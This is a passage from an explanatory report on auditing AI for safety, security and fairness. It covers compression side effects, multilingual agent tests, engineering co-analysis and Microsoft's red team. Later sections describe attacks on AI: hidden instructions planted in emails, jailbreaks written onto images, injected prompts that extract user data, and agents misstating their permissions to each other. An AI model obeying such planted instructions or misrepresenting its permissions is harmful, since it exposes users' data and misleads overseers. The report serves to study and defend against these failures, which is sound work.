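| Correct moral judgements with examples | 63.11% | 56.71% | Worse |
| Gap between groups in predictions of high income | 0.01% | 2.17% | Worse |

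A privacy auditor who tested only for memorised emails would have approved the compressed model, although it revealed personal details from the current conversation ten times as often. Asante and colleagues explain both results by the directions that compression discarded. Some stored details of the training text, and others helped the model refuse. If λₖ is the part of the internal refusal-triggering signal that lies along direction k, then the loss from keeping only the first r′ of r directions is λ²ᵣ′₊₁ + … + λ²ᵣ. Stronger compression cannot reduce this loss.

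The 3.99% leakage baseline needs care because it matches the figure Asante and colleagues list elsewhere for a version of the model trained further on mathematics. They give 1.91% for the ordinary base model, and leakage after compression is far lower than either figure. The moral judgements were a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong", so 12.84% is much worse than random guessing. The compressed model may have become unable to do the task, rather than worse at moral judgement.

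The robustness measure has a flaw like that of the decision tree's ratio in the credit example. A model that guesses on both the original and the altered text loses no accuracy, so it scores as robust. Strong compression cut Qwen-2.5 7B's accuracy loss on altered question pairs from 63.4 points to 0.02, which could mean that the model had become very robust or useless.

Asante and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a narrower task. They then told the models to behave immorally and measured how often the models labelled immoral acts "not wrong". Fine-tuning on mathematics raised this rate from 10.2% to 91.8% for the smaller base model, but only from 22.3% to 31.1% for the larger one. For the chat version of the larger model, it rose from 38.3% to 90.1%. A developer who only wanted to improve a model's mathematics would have had no reason to expect these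 changes, and could not have predicted one model's result from another's.

### Changes that improved several properties

Compression can also help. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model by storing its numbers less precisely, which is called quantisation. They compared two methods, AWQ and GPTQ. At four bits per number, both versions did nearly as well as the original on an exam covering 57 subjects, so anyone who checked only general accuracy would have thought them equally good. But with AWQ, resistance to altered text and moral judgement both improved, and fairness hardly changed. With GPTQ, resistance to altered text fell by more than 10%, and moral judgement and fairness also got worse. Part of GPTQ's loss came from unusable answers, which count as errors.

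As a repair, Lu and colleagues then ran copies of the model at three levels of precision, discarded refusals and took the majority answer. This beat the uncompressed model by up to 5.8% on their measures of trustworthiness. They left fairness out of the test because it is measured by gaps between groups rather than by correct answers, so the repair's effect on fairness is unknown.

Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers can avoid many conflicts if they know why a piece of information predicts an outcome. They simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Age affects the prediction through laboratory results, which they consider legitimate, and through insurance type, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. A standard fairness constraint weakened age's influence through both routes, reduced accuracy, and did not make the model more reliable at a hospital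 it was not trained on. Adding noise to every feature improved fairness but also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer people's insurance type.

A model that dropped only the illegitimate and unreliable information did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A model that used less causal knowledge but was trained on data from several hospitals did better at the hospital left out of training. Binkyte and colleagues built the simulation, so they knew its causes exactly, and they call the experiment a stylised proof of concept. An auditor of a real hiring model would have to argue about which causes are legitimate before applying the method.

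*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored how much each participant contributed to the accuracy, fairness and robustness of a model they trained together without pooling their data. On census data about income, participants who helped fairness also tended to help robustness. Pejo did not test any repairs, so this is weak evidence that a fairness repair would improve security.

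In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether good properties pass from one model to its successor. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters on the answers of one with 14 million. When they trained both for fairness, the larger model was fairer than the smaller, and the same was true of robustness. Unfairness fell by up to 60%, while accuracy fell by at most 1.5%.

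Privacy did not carry over from a smaller model to a larger one trained on its answers. When only the smaller model had privacy training, the share of tested text that an attacker could extract from the larger model barely moved, from 45% to 44%. When both models had the training, the attacker could extract 26% from the larger model and 14% from the smaller. Pawelczyk and colleagues used separate data and training for each property, so they did not measure whether fixing one changed another. But their result means that a developer can't reuse the smaller model's privacy certificate for the larger model.

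### Agent safety in nine languages

Public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission have tried out tests that give evidence on more than one property. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes their exercise on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The public bodies shared the work and published one report, but gave no overall verdict.

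Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. In a third set, the request was innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. These tasks covered safety and security. The comparison between languages added a fairness question, because an agent that protects English speakers better than Telugu speakers treats its users unequally.

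Human reviewers decided whether each attempt passed. Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models and types of risk. At this sample size, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the institutes ran each combination only once.

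Many failures also had little to do with harm. Agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and errors in translated software tools caused further failures in other languages. An agent that cannot complete a harmless Telugu task may pose no hazard but still gives Telugu speakers worse service. Safety and fairness testers would therefore need different breakdowns of the same pass rate.

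The institutes also used two other models to judge the attempts. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts their average disagreement with human reviewers at about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the automated judges were usually too lenient. These errors could distort comparisons between languages. Suppose agents pass 40% of tasks in both French and Telugu, but the judge wrongly approves 10% of the French failures and 30% of the Telugu ones. The reported pass rates would be 46% and 58%, so Telugu speakers would appear better protected.

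The UK led a separate part of the exercise on hacking ability, using different models and tests. The results appear in the same report as the fraud and leakage tests, but the two parts shared no test runs. Neither part tested a fix, so the exercise is evidence that safety, security and fairness testers can share runs, but not about whether their fixes conflict.

### Which retests a repair requires

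Suppose a developer hires three auditors in turn and repairs the system after each report. The safety auditor tests version 1, the security auditor tests version 2 and the fairness auditor tests version 3. The developer then sells version 4, which nobody has tested. All three reports are recent, but any of the repairs may have undone an earlier result.

An auditor can use the experiments to decide what to check again:

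| Change | Security retest | Fairness retest | Safety retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Original attacks; membership inference | Accuracy for each group | Errors on ordinary inputs |
| Extra weight on a small group | Altered inputs and group-aware membership attacks, reported by group | Original comparison between groups | Errors on ordinary inputs |
| Differentially private training | Membership inference; altered inputs | Accuracy for each group | Errors on ordinary inputs |
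| Fine-tuning on a new task | Jailbreaks, altered inputs and data leaks | Gaps between groups | Harmful answers |
| Compression | Data leaks, both from training and from conversations; altered inputs | Gaps between groups | Harmful answers and failed tasks |
| Filter that strips hidden text from CVs | New ways to hide text | Selection rates where the filter changed a CV | False statements in summaries of changed CVs |

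Asante and colleagues did not measure fairness after fine-tuning, so that entry is a precaution. The entries for the filter are inferences from the hiring example. A filter leaves the model unchanged, but it could delete legitimate text from CVs in an unusual format, which people from one country might use more often than others.

Retesting can sometimes take less work than the first test. The hiring auditors could run the same 3,000 CVs through the old and new versions and look only at the outputs that differ. If every summary and decision is identical, the old safety and fairness results still stand. This shortcut works only if the developer did not use those CVs to tune the repair. It does not work for security, because an attacker will respond to the repair with new attacks.

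Cresswell advises developers to run automated tests for every property after every change, and to decide before development which properties matter most. A security repair could make the fairness retest fail, and the fairness repair could then reopen the security hole. Without an agreed ranking, the developer would have no rule for choosing which version to sell.

### Do the effects carry over to deployed language models?

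The clearest explanations of why fixing one property changes another concern classifiers, which choose among a few fixed answers. Their decision boundaries and their accuracy for each group are easy to define. These are harder to define for a chatbot, which writes open-ended text, often for users whose group is unknown. A chatbot's developer may also fix a problem by adding an instruction or an output filter. These fixes leave the trained model unchanged, so explanations based on moving a decision boundary or clipping gradients don't apply to them.

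The language-model experiments have a different limitation, which is that Asante and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, mostly measured changes that developers make to save money or add a skill, rather than repairs. Their results support the broader claim that almost any change to a model's internal numbers may affect its safety, security or fairness. Cresswell cites one case closer to a repair, in which fine-tuning a language model for better behaviour on one topic weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

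The models were also old and small by current standards. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the versions tested have 7 or 13 billion parameters. Larger models may be less affected, but the results show no reliable trend. Fine-tuning on mathematics did far more damage to the smaller Llama 2 base model than to the larger one, but it also badly damaged the larger chat model. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the same kind of fine-tuning increased the loss of accuracy on one set of altered texts from 23.7 to 35.1 points and slightly reduced the loss on another.

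These experiments give auditors reason to retest a model after a repair, because the side effects were large, went in both directions and did not show up in general accuracy scores. The experiments are not enough to safely predict that a given repair to a current chatbot will make it less fair.

### Could separate auditors catch the same problems?

Separate auditors could catch most of these side effects. Asante and colleagues tested privacy with old company emails, robustness with altered sentences, ethics with short moral scenarios and fairness with census records. Three firms could have run those tests independently, provided they all had the same version of the model. The developer would need to freeze that version, tell every auditor about later changes and pay for the retests. A merged contract makes this easier to organise, but if the developer can alter the model halfway through,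 a merged audit can also end up testing different versions.

Separate auditors are more likely to miss problems that appear only when someone combines two kinds of data. Suppose a model withstands 95% of attacks overall, but 97% on inputs from a large group and only 77% on inputs from a group that makes up a tenth of users. The security auditor reports the average, and the fairness auditor, who tests without attacks, finds no gap. Someone has to break the attack results down by group to find the weakness. For the same reason, separate auditors are more likely to miss problems that group-aware membership attacks or tests of agent safety in different languages would reveal.

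A joint team has an obvious reason to make these comparisons, but it still has to plan them. Separate auditors can make them too if the fairness auditor receives the attack results for each case. They would then have to share sensitive details such as race and age, and Cresswell warns that collecting them for fairness work already exposes people to leaks. If three firms held copies, the data could be stolen from any of them. It would be safer for the fairness auditor to keep the only copy and send the others their results by group.

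## Joint safety and security analysis in engineering

Engineers began trying to combine safety and security analysis in the early 1990s, because a measure that serves one can defeat the other. The reinforced cockpit door is a well-known example.

### The cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit at 38,000 feet, and the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder picked up the entry buzzer, unanswered intercom calls and violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately and that the door had made it impossible for anyone to get in.

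The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525* attributed the crash to a deadlock between safety and security demands. But it was also a security failure in the ordinary sense, since the co-pilot, who was on the protected side of the cockpit door, meant to cause harm.

According to the BEA, the people who wrote the cockpit door rules had adjusted them for safety, to allow for a pilot falling ill, a sudden loss of cabin pressure, access after a crash and a faulty door. They had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. Considering both safety and security was not enough, because their scenarios left out a pilot who used the door against the rest of the crew.

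The BEA considered three redesigns: a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit, and a door placed further back so that the cockpit included a lavatory. It found that each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. It judged hijacking a greater danger than another crash like this one, and did not recommend changing the door.

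Europe's aviation safety agency had already advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA's investigators saw possible benefits but warned that the extra person could be a security risk. Although they understood the conflict well by then, they still had to choose which risk to accept.

### Two analyses of the same brakes

Car makers follow a more formal procedure, with a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, and a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard. The example below applies both to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect an obstacle. The ratings are invented, but the steps come from the standards.

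In the hazard analysis, engineers list possible malfunctions, such as hard braking on a clear road, and pair each with a driving situation, such as a busy motorway. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains the three ratings they then give:

- Exposure is how common the situation is, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent).
- Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
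- Controllability is how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm, up to C3 for the hardest cases.

The engineers add up the three numbers. False braking on a motorway might get 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and so be assigned level D, which has the strictest safety requirements. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. A lower sum, or a zero for any of the three, means no level. None of the ratings is an estimate of how often the brakes will malfunction.

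In the threat analysis, engineers start with something worth protecting, such as the braking command sent over the car's internal network. They describe the damage (the car brakes hard on a clear road), the threat (someone forges the command) and the paths an attacker could take. Suppose there are two paths, one through the car's mobile connection and one through a device plugged into its diagnostic port.

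The engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) points out that the standard does not prescribe a method for this, but they can consider the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. If several paths lead to the same threat, they can use the highest rating. If the mobile connection is rated medium and the diagnostic port low, the threat is then rated medium.

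They also rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. On the scale in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a highly feasible attack with severe impact has a risk value of 5, and each step down in feasibility or impact lowers the value by one. The forged braking command, with severe impact and medium feasibility, gets a 4.

The hazard and threat analyses use the same measure of injury. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that security engineers have to derive the safety part of their impact rating from ISO 26262. In *SaSeVAL* (2021), safety experts also check their hazards against the security engineers' damage scenarios. False braking is both a hazard and a damage scenario, while the theft of a record of the car's journeys is only a damage scenario because it injures nobody.

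The final safety and security ratings are not comparable. Suppose a malfunction is dangerous only on icy mountain roads, so engineers lower its exposure rating to E1. The sum falls to 7, and the safety level drops from D to A. But an attacker can wait until the car reaches an icy mountain road, so the security risk value stays at 4 unless such opportunities are rare enough that the engineers lower the feasibility rating.

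Even the arithmetic differs. Engineers use fault trees to break a failure down into its causes, and attack trees to do the same for attacks. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, explain that the two kinds of tree treat alternative causes differently. If either of two independent faults can disable the brakes, and each has a 10% chance of occurring, the fault tree gives:

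0.10 + 0.10 − (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.19

If an attacker can choose between two attacks that each have a 10% chance of success, the attack tree gives the higher of the two values, 0.10. Anyone who merges the trees has to decide where each rule applies.

Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 methods for modelling safety and security together. Where they could, they applied each one to the example of a locked door that keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. None of the 14 had a dedicated way to represent interactions between safety and security, or a measure for trading one off against the other. One method treats faults and attacks as the same kind of event. This lets engineers keep using their existing software, but they can't use the model to study conflicts between safety and security.

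### What researchers have measured

Joint analysis is easy to justify for the braking command. Encryption can help protect the command from attackers, but *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, points out that encrypting a message delays it, possibly beyond the time limit that safety requires. Engineers who discover this conflict late have to redo work.

It is much less clear that joint analysis finds more problems than two separate analyses. Lisova and colleagues reviewed 33 papers from 2012 to 2017, 26 of which proposed a unified analysis. Of the 33 papers, 15 supported their methods with a case study, 12 with an example, five with only a sketch and one with an empirical study. Lisova and colleagues doubted whether unified methods find hazards and vulnerabilities as well as separate ones do, and thought they might take longer. They also warned that researchers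 are less likely to publish methods that fail.

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, tried three joint methods on a three-metre model of a cargo ship. Each method found a different kind of problem:

- FMVEA, which examines components one at a time, mostly found single failures, such as a lost connection.
- STPA with its security extension, which examines control commands, found problems between components or people, such as setting a route before the dock had given permission.
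- CHASSIS, which examines how people use the system, found steps in the wrong order, such as an operator giving commands before completing the safety and security procedures.

The researchers judged FMVEA the quickest method and spent 82.5 hours on CHASSIS. They used the methods one after another on the same boat, so what they learned from one may have helped with the next. They found that the extended STPA could miss privacy leaks that did not affect the boat's movements.

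A follow-up paper, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), added dedicated security methods to STPA. A diagram of how data moved around the boat revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption. Four other methods revealed two, one, one and no threats. The researchers then did the security analysis before the safety analysis and identified further communication links that could make the boat act unsafely if compromised.

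These results are the most direct evidence that a joint analysis can leave a coverage gap and that a specialist method can fill it. The evidence is still weak, because the same researchers were analyzing the same boat a second time, and any extra effort might have turned up something new. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* avoided part of this problem by using two independent teams, but both teams used joint methods.

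None of these studies randomly assigned some teams to joint analysis and others to separate analyses. Such a trial is feasible, since researchers have run similar ones within safety and within security. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) randomly assigned participants, mostly master's students, to different safety methods. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two versions of a security method by how many threats teams found and how many of those were correct. It did not count the threats that teams missed, but a trial of joint analysis would have to.

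Many companies keep safety and security work apart. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, describe separate standards and processes, often with different teams and authorities. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) recommends keeping the analyses separate but planning when the teams exchange information. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, give an example of such an exchange, in which safety engineers replaced a wired connection near a fuel tank with a wireless one and the change triggered a security review.

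Adelard, a British safety consultancy, goes further towards merging the two analyses. It adds security prompts to its hazard meetings and brings in a wider range of specialists, partly so that clients don't pay twice for assurance. Torkildson and colleagues quote a 1999 warning by Eames and Moffett that a unified approach might hide the conflicts it should resolve. A mixed team can reduce this danger by recording safety and security requirements separately before looking for a compromise.

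### Khlaaf's argument against borrowed security methods

Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers were using security methods for a job that belongs to safety engineering. Khlaaf wrote the paper for Trail of Bits, a security company, and posted it to a preprint archive in 2026.

Safety work protects people, nature and property from harm by the system, while security work protects the system from harm by hostile people or conditions around it. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice may still be secure, because nobody has stolen, altered or disabled anything.

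Khlaaf concludes that security scores are the wrong measure of harm. Schemes such as DREAD and CVSS rank vulnerabilities, and some developers had proposed using similar scores to rank harmful AI behaviour. Khlaaf objects that threat modelling concerns what the surroundings can do to a system, not what the system can do to its surroundings, and that the scores are subjective.

Khlaaf also objects to calling some language-model testing "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In the language-model research Khlaaf discusses, testers prompted a model for harmful answers, and developers later updated the model. Khlaaf accepts that this explores harm, but says it doesn't measure how ready the model is to resist attackers, and would call it boundary or stress testing. Like the attack runs on the hiring model, these tests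 don't show how often or how badly ordinary users would be harmed.

Khlaaf also argues that a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe. For example, a self-driving car may get into the correct lane before a turn, as its designers required, but force another driver to brake sharply on the way. Designers need a separate safety requirement to prevent this.

The division between safety and security is too strict for attacks that use a system to harm other people. In the car example, the security engineers rate injuries to road users in their threat analysis because they borrow a severity scale from the safety standard. Khlaaf allows for this overlap by treating a threat as one type of hazard within a larger safety assessment.

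The criticism of red teaming applies less well to current practice. OpenAI's automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards tested resistance to attack, and Microsoft's red team uses one ontology to cover both attackers and ordinary users. However, counting successful jailbreaks still doesn't measure harm.

### One hazard in Khlaaf's framework

Khlaaf proposes a single hazard assessment for a stated use. The proposal borrows a concept from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system's designers built it to handle. A car that drives safely on motorways in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf argues that, similarly, nobody can assess a general-purpose AI model for every possible use at once, so assessors should examine each intended use separately.

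Khlaaf describes that use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and computing power. Assessors work through combinations of these and record every hazard they find. Specialists in policy, safety, security, engineering and law typically divide up the work, so they share a list of hazards and a rating scale but may use different tests.

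One of Khlaaf's examples is software that looks for skin cancer in images:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | Design, during model training |
| Hazard | Training data that do not properly identify or represent some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses the software on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| Person involved | End user |
| Part of the system | Training data |
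| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The software misses a cancer or classifies it as benign |
| Risk rating | 2B |

The 2 stands for "critical", the second-highest of four severity levels, and the B for "probable", the second-highest of five frequency levels. The severity rating is debatable, because Khlaaf's scale puts death in the highest category and a missed skin cancer can kill. Khlaaf leaves blank the fields for fixes and for the rating after those fixes.

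A mixed team could fill them in. The developer might collect more images of dark skin and retrain the model. A security specialist could point out that the new images add to a store of sensitive medical data, and that a saboteur could cause the original hazard by deleting images of dark skin. A fairness specialist would check whether the retrained model still misses more cancers on dark skin than on light skin.

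That check needs data that the table doesn't contain, so just writing "race" in the table would name the fairness problem without testing for it. Suppose the software misses 40% of cancers on dark skin and 10% on light skin. The auditors would need about 29 cancers per group to detect this gap, according to the sample-size formula for the hiring model. If one patient in 1,000 has skin cancer, a random sample would need about 29,000 patients with dark skin to include that many. The auditors would do better to collect images of confirmed cancers.

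### Frequency and feasibility

Khlaaf acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely AI hazards are. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't work out its failure rate from the design. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work and gives no calculation for the "probable" in the skin-cancer rating.

Even with good data, the frequency rating depends on what the assessors count. Suppose a clinic scans 10,000 patients a year, 1,000 of them have dark skin, and one of those 1,000 has skin cancer. If the software misses 40% of cancers on dark skin instead of 10%, it misses an average of 0.3 more cancers a year. That is about one per 33,000 scans, or one every three years at this clinic, but 300 a year across 1,000 such clinics. An assessor could defend a rating near either end of the scale, so Khlaaf's index can be criticized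 as subjective, just as the security scores can.

A stated operating domain helps because it can specify who the patients are and how many scans the assessors should consider. Developers can also measure some frequencies from records of ordinary use, as OpenAI did with past ChatGPT conversations, but not the frequency of attacks.

This supports a claim by Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, that safety and security need different "assessment semantics", meaning different rules for turning evidence into ratings. They make the claim in one sentence of their introduction, with a citation, and do not test it. Their framework covers only security. It rates the feasibility of each attack technique from 0 to 3, based on the protections visible in a project's files, and they stress that the rating is not a probability.

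Their results show the gap between overall and worst-case security. They recalculated the ratings for five open-source AI projects as if certain protections were at full strength. For KServe, software for running AI models, the summary score fell from 198 to 184, and the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. But the risk from the worst technique stayed the same because the protections against it were still missing.

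Khlaaf's single list is compatible with separate rating rules. Car makers already rate accidents and attacks on a common severity scale, but rate exposure only for accidents and feasibility only for attacks. The skin-cancer entry could likewise have one severity rating, the measured miss rate for each skin tone, and the feasibility of tampering with the training images. A hospital could then see whether retraining had closed the gap in miss rates between skin tones but left the images as easy to tamper with as before.

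## Microsoft's red team for security and responsible AI

Microsoft's AI Red Team looks for both security flaws and what the company calls responsible AI harms, such as hate speech or stereotyping. Microsoft describes it as one of the first red teams in the industry to cover both. The team's fullest public account of its work is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

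Microsoft's security and responsible AI testing share a team, tools and a format for recording findings, but they do not produce a joint verdict. The team tests Microsoft's own products and passes its findings to the product teams, which have to fix the problems. Its work is therefore closer to internal testing than to an audit that ends in a stated conclusion.

### From software flaws to harmful content

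Microsoft formally set up the team in 2018, building on its earlier red-teaming work. At first the testers looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to trick classifiers into wrong answers. In 2021 they still worked mainly on application security. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, Microsoft put language models into many more of its products, including Bing Chat in February 2023. Those products could produce offensive or illegal text, and the team's job grew to include testing for it.

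By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chart the share of each year's operations that probed for each kind of risk, but don't give exact values. They write that the team focused mainly on application security in 2021 and increasingly on responsible AI after that. The news site DIGIT reports that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024 alone, so most of the 80 or so in the paper are likely to date from that year, and the shares for the early years are probably based on few operations.

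Security testing can increase even as its share of a red team's work falls. A team might run ten operations a year, nine of them on security, and then grow to 67, half of them on security. The security share would fall from 90% to 50%, but the number of security operations would rise from nine to about 33. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report staff or hours for security or responsible AI work, so outsiders can't tell whether security testing lost staff or time when the team's remit grew.

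### One format for attackers and ordinary users

The testers describe each finding under five headings, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology:

- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person the testers are imitating.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps needed to repeat it.
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the attack possible.
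- Impact: the result, such as stolen data or harmful content.

Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message containing hidden instructions (the technique). The assistant can't reliably tell instructions from the text it is summarising (the weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link, which might install malware or steal data (the impact).

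Any security team could use this format. It also works for responsible AI because the actor can be "a typical chatbot user" as well as an attacker. In one of the paper's five case studies, which examines how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, the actor is that user and the procedure is an ordinary conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. They add that most AI safety research assumes an attacker and so overlooks such accidents.

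The ontology covers accidents and attacks together, as Khlaaf's hazard list does, but it lacks that list's heading for the group of people affected. Testers can write "bias" under weakness, but the format doesn't require them to compare how a system treats two different actors.

Some operations produce evidence about both security and safety. In one, the team tested a model that answers questions about images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers wrote the request on the image itself. The testers had used a technique from security to expose a safety failure.

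Another operation could also have tested fairness. Testers used prompts in languages with little training data to find out which internal functions an application had. They then planted instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A fairness tester would want to know whether people who speak those languages get weaker protection in everyday use. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the operation only as an example of a security attack and don't mention comparing protection across languages.

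### Gender bias in an image generator

One case study concerns a model that generates images from text, with an ordinary user as the actor. Testers wrote prompts about people in common situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues print sample images but not the counts, and they don't state how large a skew would count as a failure.

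Fifty images are enough to detect a strong stereotype. A generator equally likely to draw a male or female boss would draw 33 or more male bosses out of 50 in fewer than 2% of tests. But a generator that draws a male boss 60% of the time would reach 33 in only about 24% of tests, so the team would usually miss the skew. Someone also has to decide whether the right standard is an even split or the actual share of managers who are men.

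### Request forgery in a video application

In another case study, the actor is an attacker and the target is an application that uses generative AI to process videos. The testers examined its components and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting video.

The old version of FFmpeg allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. Some video files contain addresses from which the software should fetch more material. An attacker can upload a file whose addresses point inside the company's network, and the server may then fetch material that no outsider could reach directly. In this case, an attacker could potentially have gained access to internal resources and higher privileges. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

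| | Image generator | Video application |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Ordinary user | Attacker |
| Method | Neutral prompts, each sent 50 times | Search for outdated components, then a malicious file |
| Evidence | Hand-labelled gender across many images | A file that makes the server send a forged request |
| What counted as a finding | A stereotyped pattern, with no published threshold | A known type of flaw in a named component |
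| Repair | None described | Update and isolate the component |

Neither test depended on the other. A conventional security tester with no knowledge of AI could have found the FFmpeg flaw, and a social scientist with no knowledge of network security could have run the image test. Because the merged team tested both the software and the AI model, it found both the video flaw and the stereotypes. A team that tested only the software or only the model would have missed one of them, but two separate teams could have found both.

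### Why responsible AI harms are hard to measure

One of the paper's eight lessons is that responsible AI harms are "pervasive but difficult to measure". Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the testers don't know how often it would do so again, because the model's answers vary by chance. They also don't know why the model answered as it did, so they can't predict which other prompts would have the same effect. And people disagree about what is harmful, so the testers need a detailed policy before they can score the answer. Security flaws in ordinary software are usually easier to reproduce, explain and rank by severity.

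These difficulties also apply to attacks on language models. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the reason may be unknown. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that an attack's success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. The FFmpeg flaw was easy to assess mainly because it was in conventional software. If the security testers had attacked the image generator itself, they would have faced much the same measurement problem as their colleagues.

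Like the attack runs on the hiring model, the team's findings can't show how often ordinary users meet a harm, so the word "pervasive" also needs some care. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept a division of work in which partner teams at Microsoft run benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) and the red team looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes "systematic measurement" separately from the red team's work, and lists a benchmark for the fair representation of people as part of that measurement. So some of the company's fairness evidence comes from outside its merged red team.

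### Unfairness that the team's definition leaves out

Bullwinkel and colleagues define safety impacts as the generation of illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material. Microsoft had earlier described its security red teaming as part of a larger effort that covered all the company's AI principles, including fairness. The image test shows that the team interprets its newer definition loosely, since a picture of a male boss is not harmful content by itself. But a tester who applied the definition strictly would overlook several kinds of unfairness:

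- Unequal decisions: a hiring model that shortlists men more often than women may produce nothing except "yes" and "no".
- Unequal quality: an assistant that makes more mistakes in Telugu than in English may never write anything offensive.
- Unequal refusals: a filter that blocks more harmless requests from one group looks cautious to someone who counts only harmful answers.

Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1 in 2025, its developers made a filter more sensitive to reduce the risk of worrying images of children. Microsoft acknowledges that the change also blocked some harmless images, and considers this acceptable given the risk. A fairness tester would check whether the filter wrongly blocked images of some groups of children more than others, but the published case study has no such comparison. It lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks for MAI-Image-1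 and its successor, but not gender bias, which the red team had looked for in the earlier generator.

A separate Microsoft programme deals with some of these problems by reviewing "sensitive uses", including systems that affect people's legal status or life opportunities. It handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. One was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The reviewers worked with the red team and identified jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful content, accuracy and robustness as key risks. Cowork refuses to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. That rule prevents one kind of discrimination, but testers would still need to compare results across groups of employees to learn whether Cowork serves them equally well.

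The red team's latest list of new problems covers only security and control. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), Microsoft added seven ways agents can fail, after a year of testing them. They include malicious plug-ins, hidden text on a screen that an agent reads, and agents that misstate their permissions to each other. Testers exploited human approval most consistently. For example, they could send so many requests that users clicked "yes" without reading them.

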